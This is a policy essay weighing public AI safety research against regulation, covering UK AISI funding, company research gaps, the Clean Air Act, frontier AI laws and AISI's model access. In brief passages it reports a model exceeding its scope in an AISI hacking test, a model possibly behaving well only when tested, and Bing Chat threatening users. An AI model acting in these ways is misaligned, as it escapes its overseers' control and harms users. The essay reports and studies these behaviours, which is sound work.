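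Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of doom. They call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". But their estimate, too, compares a risky future with one in which the payments make a good outcome certain, and no research programme can guarantee that.

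Jones's calculation does not favour research over rules either. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Spending to make AI safer could similarly include the cost of complying with a law or of releasing a model later. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would need legislation.

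Despite these doubts, his figures are so far above present budgets that the case for spending more is fairly clear. One per cent of US GDP is about $850 per person per year. The £15 million for AISI's Alignment Project is roughly 22p per UK resident in total. In Jones's model the first money spent does the most good, so if a large budget is justified, a small one is too.

Safety research on frontier models needs a lot of computing power, however, and public grants cannot determine how companies use theirs. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on research into aligning superintelligent systems. By September 2024 it had disbanded the team created for that work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to making models more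 capable and 45% to customers. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts, but the reason for acting early applies more generally: knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the danger still to come. In Gan's model a regulator chooses the allocation, which a body that only funds research could not do.

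### Which topics companies neglect

The public-good argument is useful in practice because companies have much stronger incentives to work on some safety topics than on others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found that 39% were about improving human feedback in training and 24% were about interpretability. Two papers covered safety by design, meaning systems built to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. One covered "model organisms", which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem. None was mainly about AI control or about risks from several AI systems interacting.

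Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial incentives that might explain which safety research companies pursue: reputation, regulation and making products more useful. Research on human feedback serves all three. Research on model organisms can work against a company's interests, because demonstrating how a model could deceive people may encourage new regulation. If an accident follows, a court may also be more likely to find that the company knew of the danger and was negligent. When several companies' systems cause harm together, blame is hard to assign, so no single company has much reason to study the problem. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside support.

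Their count is more than two years old, leaves out unpublished work, and misses some relevant research at DeepMind. But the *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security had broadly similar findings. The experts gave high priority to multi-agent safety and applied security, and although companies were active in some of the top-ranked areas, the survey found plenty of room for outside funding. It had too few responses to assess every area well.

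A broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities and found a different gap. The companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities' papers, dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people are using the systems, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability.

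Grants alone would not close this second gap, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, and outside researchers can rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues want structured access to these data. Some companies might provide it voluntarily, but disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. A legal duty, perhaps with some protection from liability, is therefore more likely to produce the data researchers need.

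Only some of AISI's topics fall in areas that companies have neglected. Its control team works on a subject that none of the companies' 80 papers covered, although Delaney and colleagues expected that to change if outsiders showed promising results. Debate, the subject of AISI's most detailed safety case, belongs to human feedback, the category in which the companies had published most. But debate is not yet much use in products, so companies have less reason to pursue it than other work on feedback. A public funder should therefore look at particular problems and not just at broad categories.

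The list of incentives also counts against delaying regulation. Companies do some safety research because they expect to need it to comply with regulation. If they had to show that a model no longer had dangerous knowledge of biology, for example, they would have more reason to study how to remove it. A government that promised not to regulate until the research was finished would weaken one of companies' reasons for doing it.

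### Safety research that also speeds AI up

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful to users. Irving says he left industry partly because of this double effect. He thought safety work in a laboratory improved safety but also sped up AI overall. Although he thought the benefits often outweighed the harm, he found the trade-off uncomfortable day to day.

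In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and tests of general ability. They found that many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore get a better safety score just by training a bigger model, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

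For a public funder, the finding is mainly a warning about wasted money. If a safety score improves whenever models become more capable, companies will raise it without public money. The finding is weaker evidence that safety research accelerates AI, because two scores can be correlated without work on one improving the other. It also dates from 2024, and developers have since changed many of their tests.

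A safety body can reduce both problems by choosing topics that companies would not pursue for profit. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated by experiment from general improvements in capabilities. Research on controlling a hostile model probably meets this standard better than research on getting more accurate answers. The separation will never be perfect. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and Gan notes that an outsider who can see how much computing power a company uses may still not know which kind of research it is doing.

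This weakens the case for subsidising safety research in general, but not the case for funding its neglected parts. Where the research happens also matters. A method for training better assistants is likely to reach products quickly if a frontier company develops it, while a theorem about when training can fail is less likely to speed anything up.

### Premise 3: research suits a body without enforcement powers

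AISI has scientists and some secure access but no legal powers, so it seems sensible for it to focus on research and testing and leave enforcement to others.

AISI's research mandate can guide how its director divides up a budget, but this doesn't justify the mandate or give Parliament a reason to avoid legislation. Parliament could give AISI, or a separate regulator, a right of access to models. A minister who declines to do either cannot then argue that research must be the best policy because the government has only a research body.

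Some of AISI's advantages also favour testing over technical solutions. Classified knowledge is useful for weapons tests, but a university mathematician can prove a theorem about debate without any special access. AISI's secure access is most relevant to control and safeguards research, where a method that works on a small public model may fail on the systems that companies run.

Nelson later came to think that his early work had paid too little attention to what different institutions do well. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, he argues that an explanation of public research has to cover not just market failure but also what universities, public laboratories and companies are each good at, who pays them and on what terms. His 1959 paper had already argued that universities and public laboratories generally suit basic research better than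 companies because they are used to publishing their findings in full. Applied to AISI, this supports the grants for outside academics more clearly than it supports a large in-house research staff.

Irving's reasons for joining AISI illustrate another purpose of an in-house staff. He wanted to inform governments about the risks and how to reduce them, and to improve society's ability to coordinate on decisions that lower risk. He thought that every part of AI safety was short of people, but that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. He discussed the decision with many people, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

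Before joining, Irving asked what he would work on, since AISI already had people running evaluations. When someone asked what he thought, he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He has since spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, though he also advises on evaluations and diplomacy, and he attended the Seoul summit with the British delegation. He describes this as technical work motivated by policy. He wants more safety researchers to follow him, but not all of them.

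His account supports having researchers in government but not putting research ahead of rules, because much of the value he sees lies in helping governments make better decisions, which may include decisions to regulate. In February 2026, several regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they were short of resources and that legal powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A research body could provide some of the expertise they lack.

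### Premise 4: methods cross borders

Developers in California or Hangzhou can use a safety method as soon as it is published. Since most frontier developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, British money spent on a good method could protect people from more models than the same amount spent on legislation.

Research also attracts partners that a national law would not. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charitable funders among the backers of the Alignment Project. The project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud computers.

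However, a method spreads to another country only if developers there choose to use it. Laws can also affect foreign companies, because a large market can set conditions for selling there, and a company may find it cheaper to build one compliant model than two. The European Union can rely on this more than Britain can, and the United States has most of the leading developers within its own jurisdiction. Premise 4 therefore gives Britain a fair reason to rank research above national legislation, but gives the United States hardly any.

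Even for Britain, the advantage depends on openness. The Alignment Project also brings in private investors to back "commercial alignment solutions". A start-up may turn a method into a product that companies will buy, which would help with adoption. But investors need a return, and they usually get one by restricting who can use the idea. Nelson warned that someone who patents knowledge that is mainly useful for further research can shut out other researchers who might have improved on it. If a method's owner keeps it secret or licenses it at a high price, fewer people can use it, which weakens the case for spending public money on it.

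Publishing research on how to defeat a safeguard may help attackers, so a safety body may have to share it privately with developers it trusts. Such research reaches fewer countries than a published theorem would, and the developers left out may be those with the weakest safeguards.

### Premise 5: research is easier to agree on

There is fairly good evidence that research meets less resistance than regulation. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the UK launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The same administration had just told its own AI centre to oppose burdensome regulation abroad. Anthropic and Amazon, which a strict law would bind, supported the project.

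The British government also presented the research as good for business, saying that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". A finance ministry hoping for growth can accept such research more easily than a proposal to delay products.

A policy may meet little resistance because it requires little of anyone. Companies have no reason to oppose research that they can use or ignore as they wish. A government can also use research as an excuse to put off harder decisions, since it can always say that the science isn't ready. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, but this does not show that its safety institute caused the delay. Ministers may have preferred not to regulate, and might have done even less without the institute.

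The premise is better defended on practical grounds. A funded project produces something now, while a bill may never pass, and the project's results may make a later bill easier to write. This is a reason to start research without waiting for agreement on regulation, but not to stop seeking that agreement.

### Harms that have no technical fix

A programme that looks for technical solutions will tend to choose problems that might have them. This worries people who are mainly concerned with how AI affects rights today. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported on AI in September 2026 and emphasised three principles: equality and non-discrimination, privacy, and the right to an effective remedy. The government's response was due by 14 November. When it did not arrive, campaigners from ten organisations, including Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, wrote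 to the prime minister on 17 November. They asked for a bill with binding duties on companies, bans on some uses of AI, and an independent regulator.

The right to a remedy is the clearest example of something research cannot supply. If an automated system wrongly leads an official to refuse someone housing, interpretability might help explain the mistake, and a better model might make fewer of them. But the person still needs someone with the legal authority to overturn the decision and award compensation.

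Published research shows a similar division. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Eight mentioned race, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

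Part of the gap between 11% and 78% follows from how Silva and Oduro defined the two categories. They defined ethics papers as those about harm to people and groups, including discrimination, and safety papers as those about problems such as misuse and loss of control. The reliance on automated metrics is more revealing, because a metric calculated from a model's answers will miss most of what happens to people after someone acts on those answers. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that companies and technical researchers overlook how AI may cause addiction or erode people's skills.

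AISI could reply that it was never meant to deal with every harm from AI. A specialist body has to choose which harms to work on, and catastrophic misuse is a reasonable choice for one with access to classified information. Other organisations can protect people from discrimination, and a government can fund research on the risk of biological weapons while enforcing equality law. This is a good answer to anyone who wants AISI itself to deal with every harm.

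The case for putting technical solutions first is weaker for a whole government than for a safety body. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, ministers described the scope of their promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the bill was likely to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Other expert witnesses warned that Britain's "deregulatory" approach would not protect people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and could deal with the harms that AISI leaves out, but they told Parliament they were short of money.

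## Rules that do not wait for a technical solution

Premise 1 of the case for research was that a law can require only what someone knows how to do. How much this should delay a rule depends on what the rule requires developers to do.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules prescribe a method. For example, a law might require every frontier developer to train its models through debate. The premise is right about rules like this, because debate is not ready.

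Other rules prescribe a result and let companies work out how to achieve it. For example, a car may emit only so many grams of a pollutant per mile, or a model may not give a beginner useful help with a biological weapon. A legislature can pass such a rule before any company can meet it, as long as inspectors can tell whether a company has done so.

A company can already obey some rules without any new science, such as rules to publish its safety policy, report accidents, give outside testers access to a model, or stop development when a model reaches a stated threshold. The duty to stop is the hardest of these to apply, at least when the threshold is a level of ability, like Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

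### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

The main laws on frontier models rely mostly on disclosure and reporting. California's SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group to design a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026.

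Those duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework setting out its capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, its measures for reducing that risk, and its internal governance. As the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains, developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model. Every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not lie about any of this.

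The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as it follows that framework. A published promise to halt at some threshold is therefore legally binding until the developer changes it, and the developer must publish any change within 30 days.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. According to the National Law Review, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts if a model subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An episode like AISI's hacking test, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope, would probably not qualify if nobody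 was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. Near misses show what could go wrong before anyone is injured, so excluding them weakens a law meant to provide early warning. The public will also see little detail, because the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

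Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This difference may become important because New York can update some of the details without going back to the legislature.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the supporting standards were late, but it has not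 postponed the duties for general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk |
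| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Required | Required without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of the three laws, only the EU's gives officials a clear right to examine a model themselves and order its withdrawal. California requires developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The European duty to reduce systemic risk is also a rule about results, although the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

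None of these laws had to wait for a solution to alignment, but they also do fairly little to produce one. Supporters of regulation usually cite car regulation as evidence that a law can lead to technology that doesn't yet exist.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

At first, in the early 1960s, California would not require pollution controls on cars until developers had shown that the controls worked at a reasonable cost. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, call this "technology-following". Regulators had to certify two devices before they could require any, so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. This gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress.

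In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet a new state standard until 1967. Three months later California certified four devices from independent companies, which meant the carmakers had to comply in 1966. By August they had announced their own engine modifications, which would be ready on time. They used none of the four certified devices, and many independent developers left the field. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since as early as 1953 not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled that year. The settlement does not prove a conspiracy, but it is hard to believe that the companies discovered their solution between March and August.

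A government that promises to require an AI safety method as soon as one works could create the same incentive. AI companies publish a good deal of safety research, and public bodies can fund work that companies would prefer to avoid. But the independent inventors in California produced working devices and still lost their market. A start-up selling alignment methods would face a similar risk if no developer had to buy them.

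Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 and set a strict limit on nitrogen oxides for 1976. No existing technology could meet these standards, and the Act did not specify which technology to use. Senator Edmund Muskie argued that Congress should decide what public health required, even if that meant asking industry to do something that seemed impossible.

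The carmakers resisted. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, on the Cry Wolf Project's campaigning website, quotes a General Motors vice president who told Congress in 1972 that fitting catalytic converters to all the company's 1975 models might stop production completely. The companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the deadline for a year, and when it refused, they went to court. In April 1973, after the court sent the case back, the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, gave them the extra year but set interim standards. He explained in the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) that the Act allowed him to suspend the deadline for only one year, so the companies turned to Congress. According to the EPA's *Milestones*, Congress postponed the standards in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

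| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970 | Limit after the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile by 1975 | The same limit by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile by 1975 | The same limit by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile by 1976 | 1 gram per mile by 1981 |

Meanwhile, manufacturers fitted 1975 models with first-generation catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so oil companies had to sell unleaded petrol, which greatly reduced the lead in the air. In 1981 most new cars had a more advanced converter, with oxygen sensors and an on-board computer, and met the amended standards for the first time.

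The law's result therefore came five or six years late, and the limit on nitrogen oxides was two and a half times the original. That limit was still about 70% below the 3.6 grams per mile that typical new cars had emitted before regulation, according to the EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, thinks carmakers would probably not have begun this work without regulation, and the 1964 episode supports her view.

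Technology-forcing rules do not always come this close to their targets. California later required carmakers to sell a set share of zero-emission vehicles, but had to modify the rule several times and scale it back. Miller and Solomon still credit the rule with faster progress in electric and hybrid cars, so a missed target can be useful if companies learn from trying to meet it.

### How AI differs from cars

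Johnson explains that a performance standard needs a criterion and a testing protocol. Inspectors can run a car through a fixed test and measure its emissions. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a much stronger AI system would turn against its users. A law based on one of the safety scores that Ren and colleagues criticised might simply reward companies for making more capable models.

Even a good measure is not enough if a product behaves differently when it is tested. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that kept the nitrogen oxide controls fully working only when it detected test conditions. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn during training to behave well when it recognises a test, without anyone at the company intending it.

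Technology-forcing is more promising for safeguards against misuse. A regulator could require that a team of experts, given a fixed number of days, fail to get specified kinds of help with weapons from a model. The test would still miss attacks nobody thought to try, but companies would know what they had to achieve and could compete to do it cheaply.

Delay is also riskier with AI than with cars. Congress could postpone its emissions deadlines because an extra year of dirty exhaust, though harmful, did not prevent it from cleaning up later cars. If it postponed an AI safety standard and companies kept releasing models, one failure might do damage that no later rule could repair, and governments cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An AI rule would therefore have to delay the product until it met the standard, which would cost the company much more than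 a delayed standard and give it a stronger reason to lobby for exceptions. Frontier developers also release new models every few months, whereas cars that met the Clean Air Act's amended standards arrived eleven years after the Act.

The comparison holds better for industry structure. A few large carmakers wanted to sell in the United States and could not easily ignore its law. Similarly, a few companies develop most frontier models, and most of them want American and European customers.

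### Research subsidies and rules in a climate model

The Clean Air Act shows that a rule can lead to research, but not whether paying for the research directly would have worked better. *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares these options for carbon dioxide in a model of the US electricity industry.

Their model has two stages. In the first, which lasts five years, companies generate electricity and can invest in renewable energy research. What they learn makes renewable electricity cheaper during the second stage, which lasts 20 years. Companies capture only half the value of the knowledge they create, which is the public-good problem that Nelson and Arrow described.

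Fischer and Newell started with a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which cut total emissions by 4.8%. They then calculated how strong each of five other policies would have to be to achieve the same cut, and what each would cost the economy, not counting the environmental benefits.

| Policy | What it does | Cost relative to the emissions price |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | Charges for each ton of carbon dioxide | 1.00 |
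| Emissions performance standard | Limits average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 |
| Tax on fossil-fuel electricity | Charges for each unit, whether from coal or gas | 1.61 |
| Renewables requirement | Sets a minimum share for renewable electricity | 2.04 |
| Renewables production subsidy | Pays for each unit of renewable electricity | 2.47 |
| Research subsidy | Pays part of the cost of renewables research | 12.49 |

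The research subsidy was so expensive mainly because it cut emissions by only 0.4% in the first stage. It gave nobody a reason to burn less coal during the research, so almost the whole cut had to come later, when renewable electricity had to be cheap enough to displace fossil fuels without any other help. To make it that cheap, the government paid 88% of research costs, and research grew to about 41 times its original level. Meanwhile, companies and consumers passed up cheaper ways to reduce emissions, such as switching from coal to gas or using less electricity.

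The research subsidy was also the most expensive policy in all 11 variations that Fischer and Newell tried. Its cost ranged from about 3.5 to 44 times that of the emissions price, so the ranking is much more reliable than the exact ratio.

The cheapest way to achieve the same 4.8% cut was to combine a price of $4.50 per ton with a government subsidy for half the cost of research and a small subsidy for renewable electricity. This package produced a small net gain of about $40 million a year, whereas the $7 price alone cost about $240 million. The model contains two problems, pollution that companies don't pay for and knowledge that they can't fully profit from, and no single policy corrects both. Most of the emissions cut came from the price, because the research subsidy, which produced most of the financial gain, would have cut emissions by only 1.4% on its own.

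This also bears on the argument that governments should choose research because it meets less resistance. Fischer and Newell found that even if a modest emissions price was politically impossible, research alone was not the next best choice, because a performance standard achieved the same cut in emissions at far lower cost.

Their ranking may not hold for AI. They studied a modest emissions target and gradual improvements to existing technology, and they thought research would probably matter more where deep cuts needed a breakthrough. Making a much stronger AI system safe looks more like a problem that needs a breakthrough. Regulators can also price emissions by the ton, but they have no comparable measure of AI risk. And if developers had no cheap way to reduce risk today, a rule could do little except stop them from releasing models.

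For present systems, though, developers have some useful measures, including monitoring, restricted access and better security. If a government only funded research, companies could neglect these measures in the meantime, much as the power companies in the model kept burning coal. In one respect, the model may also overstate what research can achieve without rules. Companies buy renewable electricity without being told to once it is cheap enough, but a safety method that makes an AI system slower or less useful may never win customers in that way, however much research goes into it.

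### Regulating before the evidence is complete

Even if governments should eventually use both technical solutions and regulation, they still have to decide when to regulate. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is difficult, in what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

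Johnson thinks that Collingridge overstated the second half. Cars were already widespread by 1970, yet regulation changed them more than anyone involved had expected and helped to computerize them. But this took decades and relied on manufacturers replacing old models with new ones. The example is less reassuring for a technology that could do serious harm before its next redesign.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

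Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can use regulation to get evidence sooner, whereas both dilemmas assume that evidence arrives while governments wait. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. When evidence is weak, governments may have a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they also have a reason to introduce process regulation, which can produce more evidence.

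Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The UK had adopted one by setting up a government institute.

Companies have good commercial reasons not to produce this evidence voluntarily. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If the law requires the document, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no record, and it has a reason to make sure the record shows careful work.

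Some people who ask for more evidence first agree with this. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said risk management should be "rooted in science and fact", and a year later he signed a disclosure law. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments pursue "highly committal policy". They too called for incident reporting and a registry, though they did not say what regulators should do. Casper and colleagues criticise them because five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that their argument is wrong.

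Casper and colleagues make a strong case for disclosure, incident reporting and independent testing. Their argument does not cover a duty to stop at a threshold, which is a substantive rule because it limits what a developer can do. A government that wants such a duty needs another argument, for instance that a catastrophe would be permanent, which is worse than the expense of a mistaken pause. It is also too soon to know how much useful evidence the new laws will produce, since California's first public summaries of incidents are not due until next month.

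### The costs of early rules

Even disclosure takes staff time, and some of the paperwork will be useless. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, including risk assessments. If so, compliance will cost those companies little, but the rules will change less of what they do. The rules would then help mainly by stopping companies from dropping their promises and by binding competitors that never made any.

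Forecasts of compliance costs are often poor. General Motors did not have to stop production in 1975. The EPA, which is not neutral about its own programmes, says some air pollution programmes cost less than forecast because analysts had not allowed for future innovation. But the carmakers were right that they could not meet the original deadlines, so dismissing every industry warning would be a mistake.

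A more serious objection is that early rules can lock in weak methods. If a law names a particular filter, companies may keep it after researchers find a better method, because only the filter counts toward compliance. This is a strong reason not to prescribe methods yet. Rules about results are more flexible but can still lock in a poor test. Disclosure rules do the least damage of this kind, especially if officials can revise them without new legislation, as they can in New York.

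Fixed costs weigh most on small firms, which have fewer lawyers and engineers. California and New York largely deal with this through the $500 million revenue threshold. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had many customers, and would then have lighter duties than an established competitor with a similar product. A revenue threshold is a reasonable compromise for annual reports, but it would make little sense for a duty to stop. Such a duty would barely affect a small firm whose models were nowhere near the threshold for stopping, and a small firm whose models had reached it would be as dangerous as a large one.

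Companies also dislike following different rules in every state. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress is also considering its own bills. The companies' complaint is reasonable, although New York has reduced the problem by copying much of California's law. Carmakers had the same complaint in the 1960s. California was such a large market that they could almost treat its standards as national ones, and Johnson argues that this gave them a reason to want a single federal standard.

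## What a research body can do without legal powers

Britain has no law on frontier models, so AISI depends on cooperation. To make AI safer without legal powers, a safety body needs access to models, preferably before release, and enough independence that neither the companies it tests nor the ministers it serves can decide what it reports. It also needs developers or governments to act on what it finds.

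### How AISI lost and regained access

AISI's access to models was patchy at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. By summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were sharing models early under voluntary agreements, according to Paul Sandle of Reuters. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

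These agreements were between AISI and the companies, but the US government was gaining a say in who could use the strongest American models. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the lists of partners who received some of these models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called this voluntary, but people who had spoken to CNBC disputed that. Over the summer the administration also temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model.

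On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, without first giving it to AISI. The journalist Paul Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week. Asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners.

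On 22 September the two companies released three more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

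The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal.

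Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was about 40 days. It is also unclear how consistently the White House applied its policy, since AISI had tested Astra in early September, though US agencies may have finished with that model first.

The damage to AISI's work was probably modest. AISI could still test any model on public sale, including Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. But testing Fable shows mainly what the safeguards let through. AISI needed Mythos 5.1, which it did not have, to find out what a hacker could do with the underlying model. As companies reserve more of their strongest systems for vetted users, testing after release will become a poorer substitute for early access.

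The episode also undermines the usual defence of voluntary testing, that companies have good reasons to cooperate. Anthropic may have been willing to share Mythos 5.1, but its own government had recently shown that it could block the company's exports, so a request from the White House was hard to refuse.

### The access companies give to private evaluators

METR, a private American nonprofit, tested Mythos 5.1's effect on AI research while AISI, a British government body, was still waiting for access to the model. Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment that the risk was low.

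Companies widened this kind of access in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

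| Evaluator | Basis for access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | It publishes some findings and shares others privately |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with developers | It has stopped publishing its reports on models |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Employee-like access, by agreement | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
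| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models | Set by law, not by the developer |

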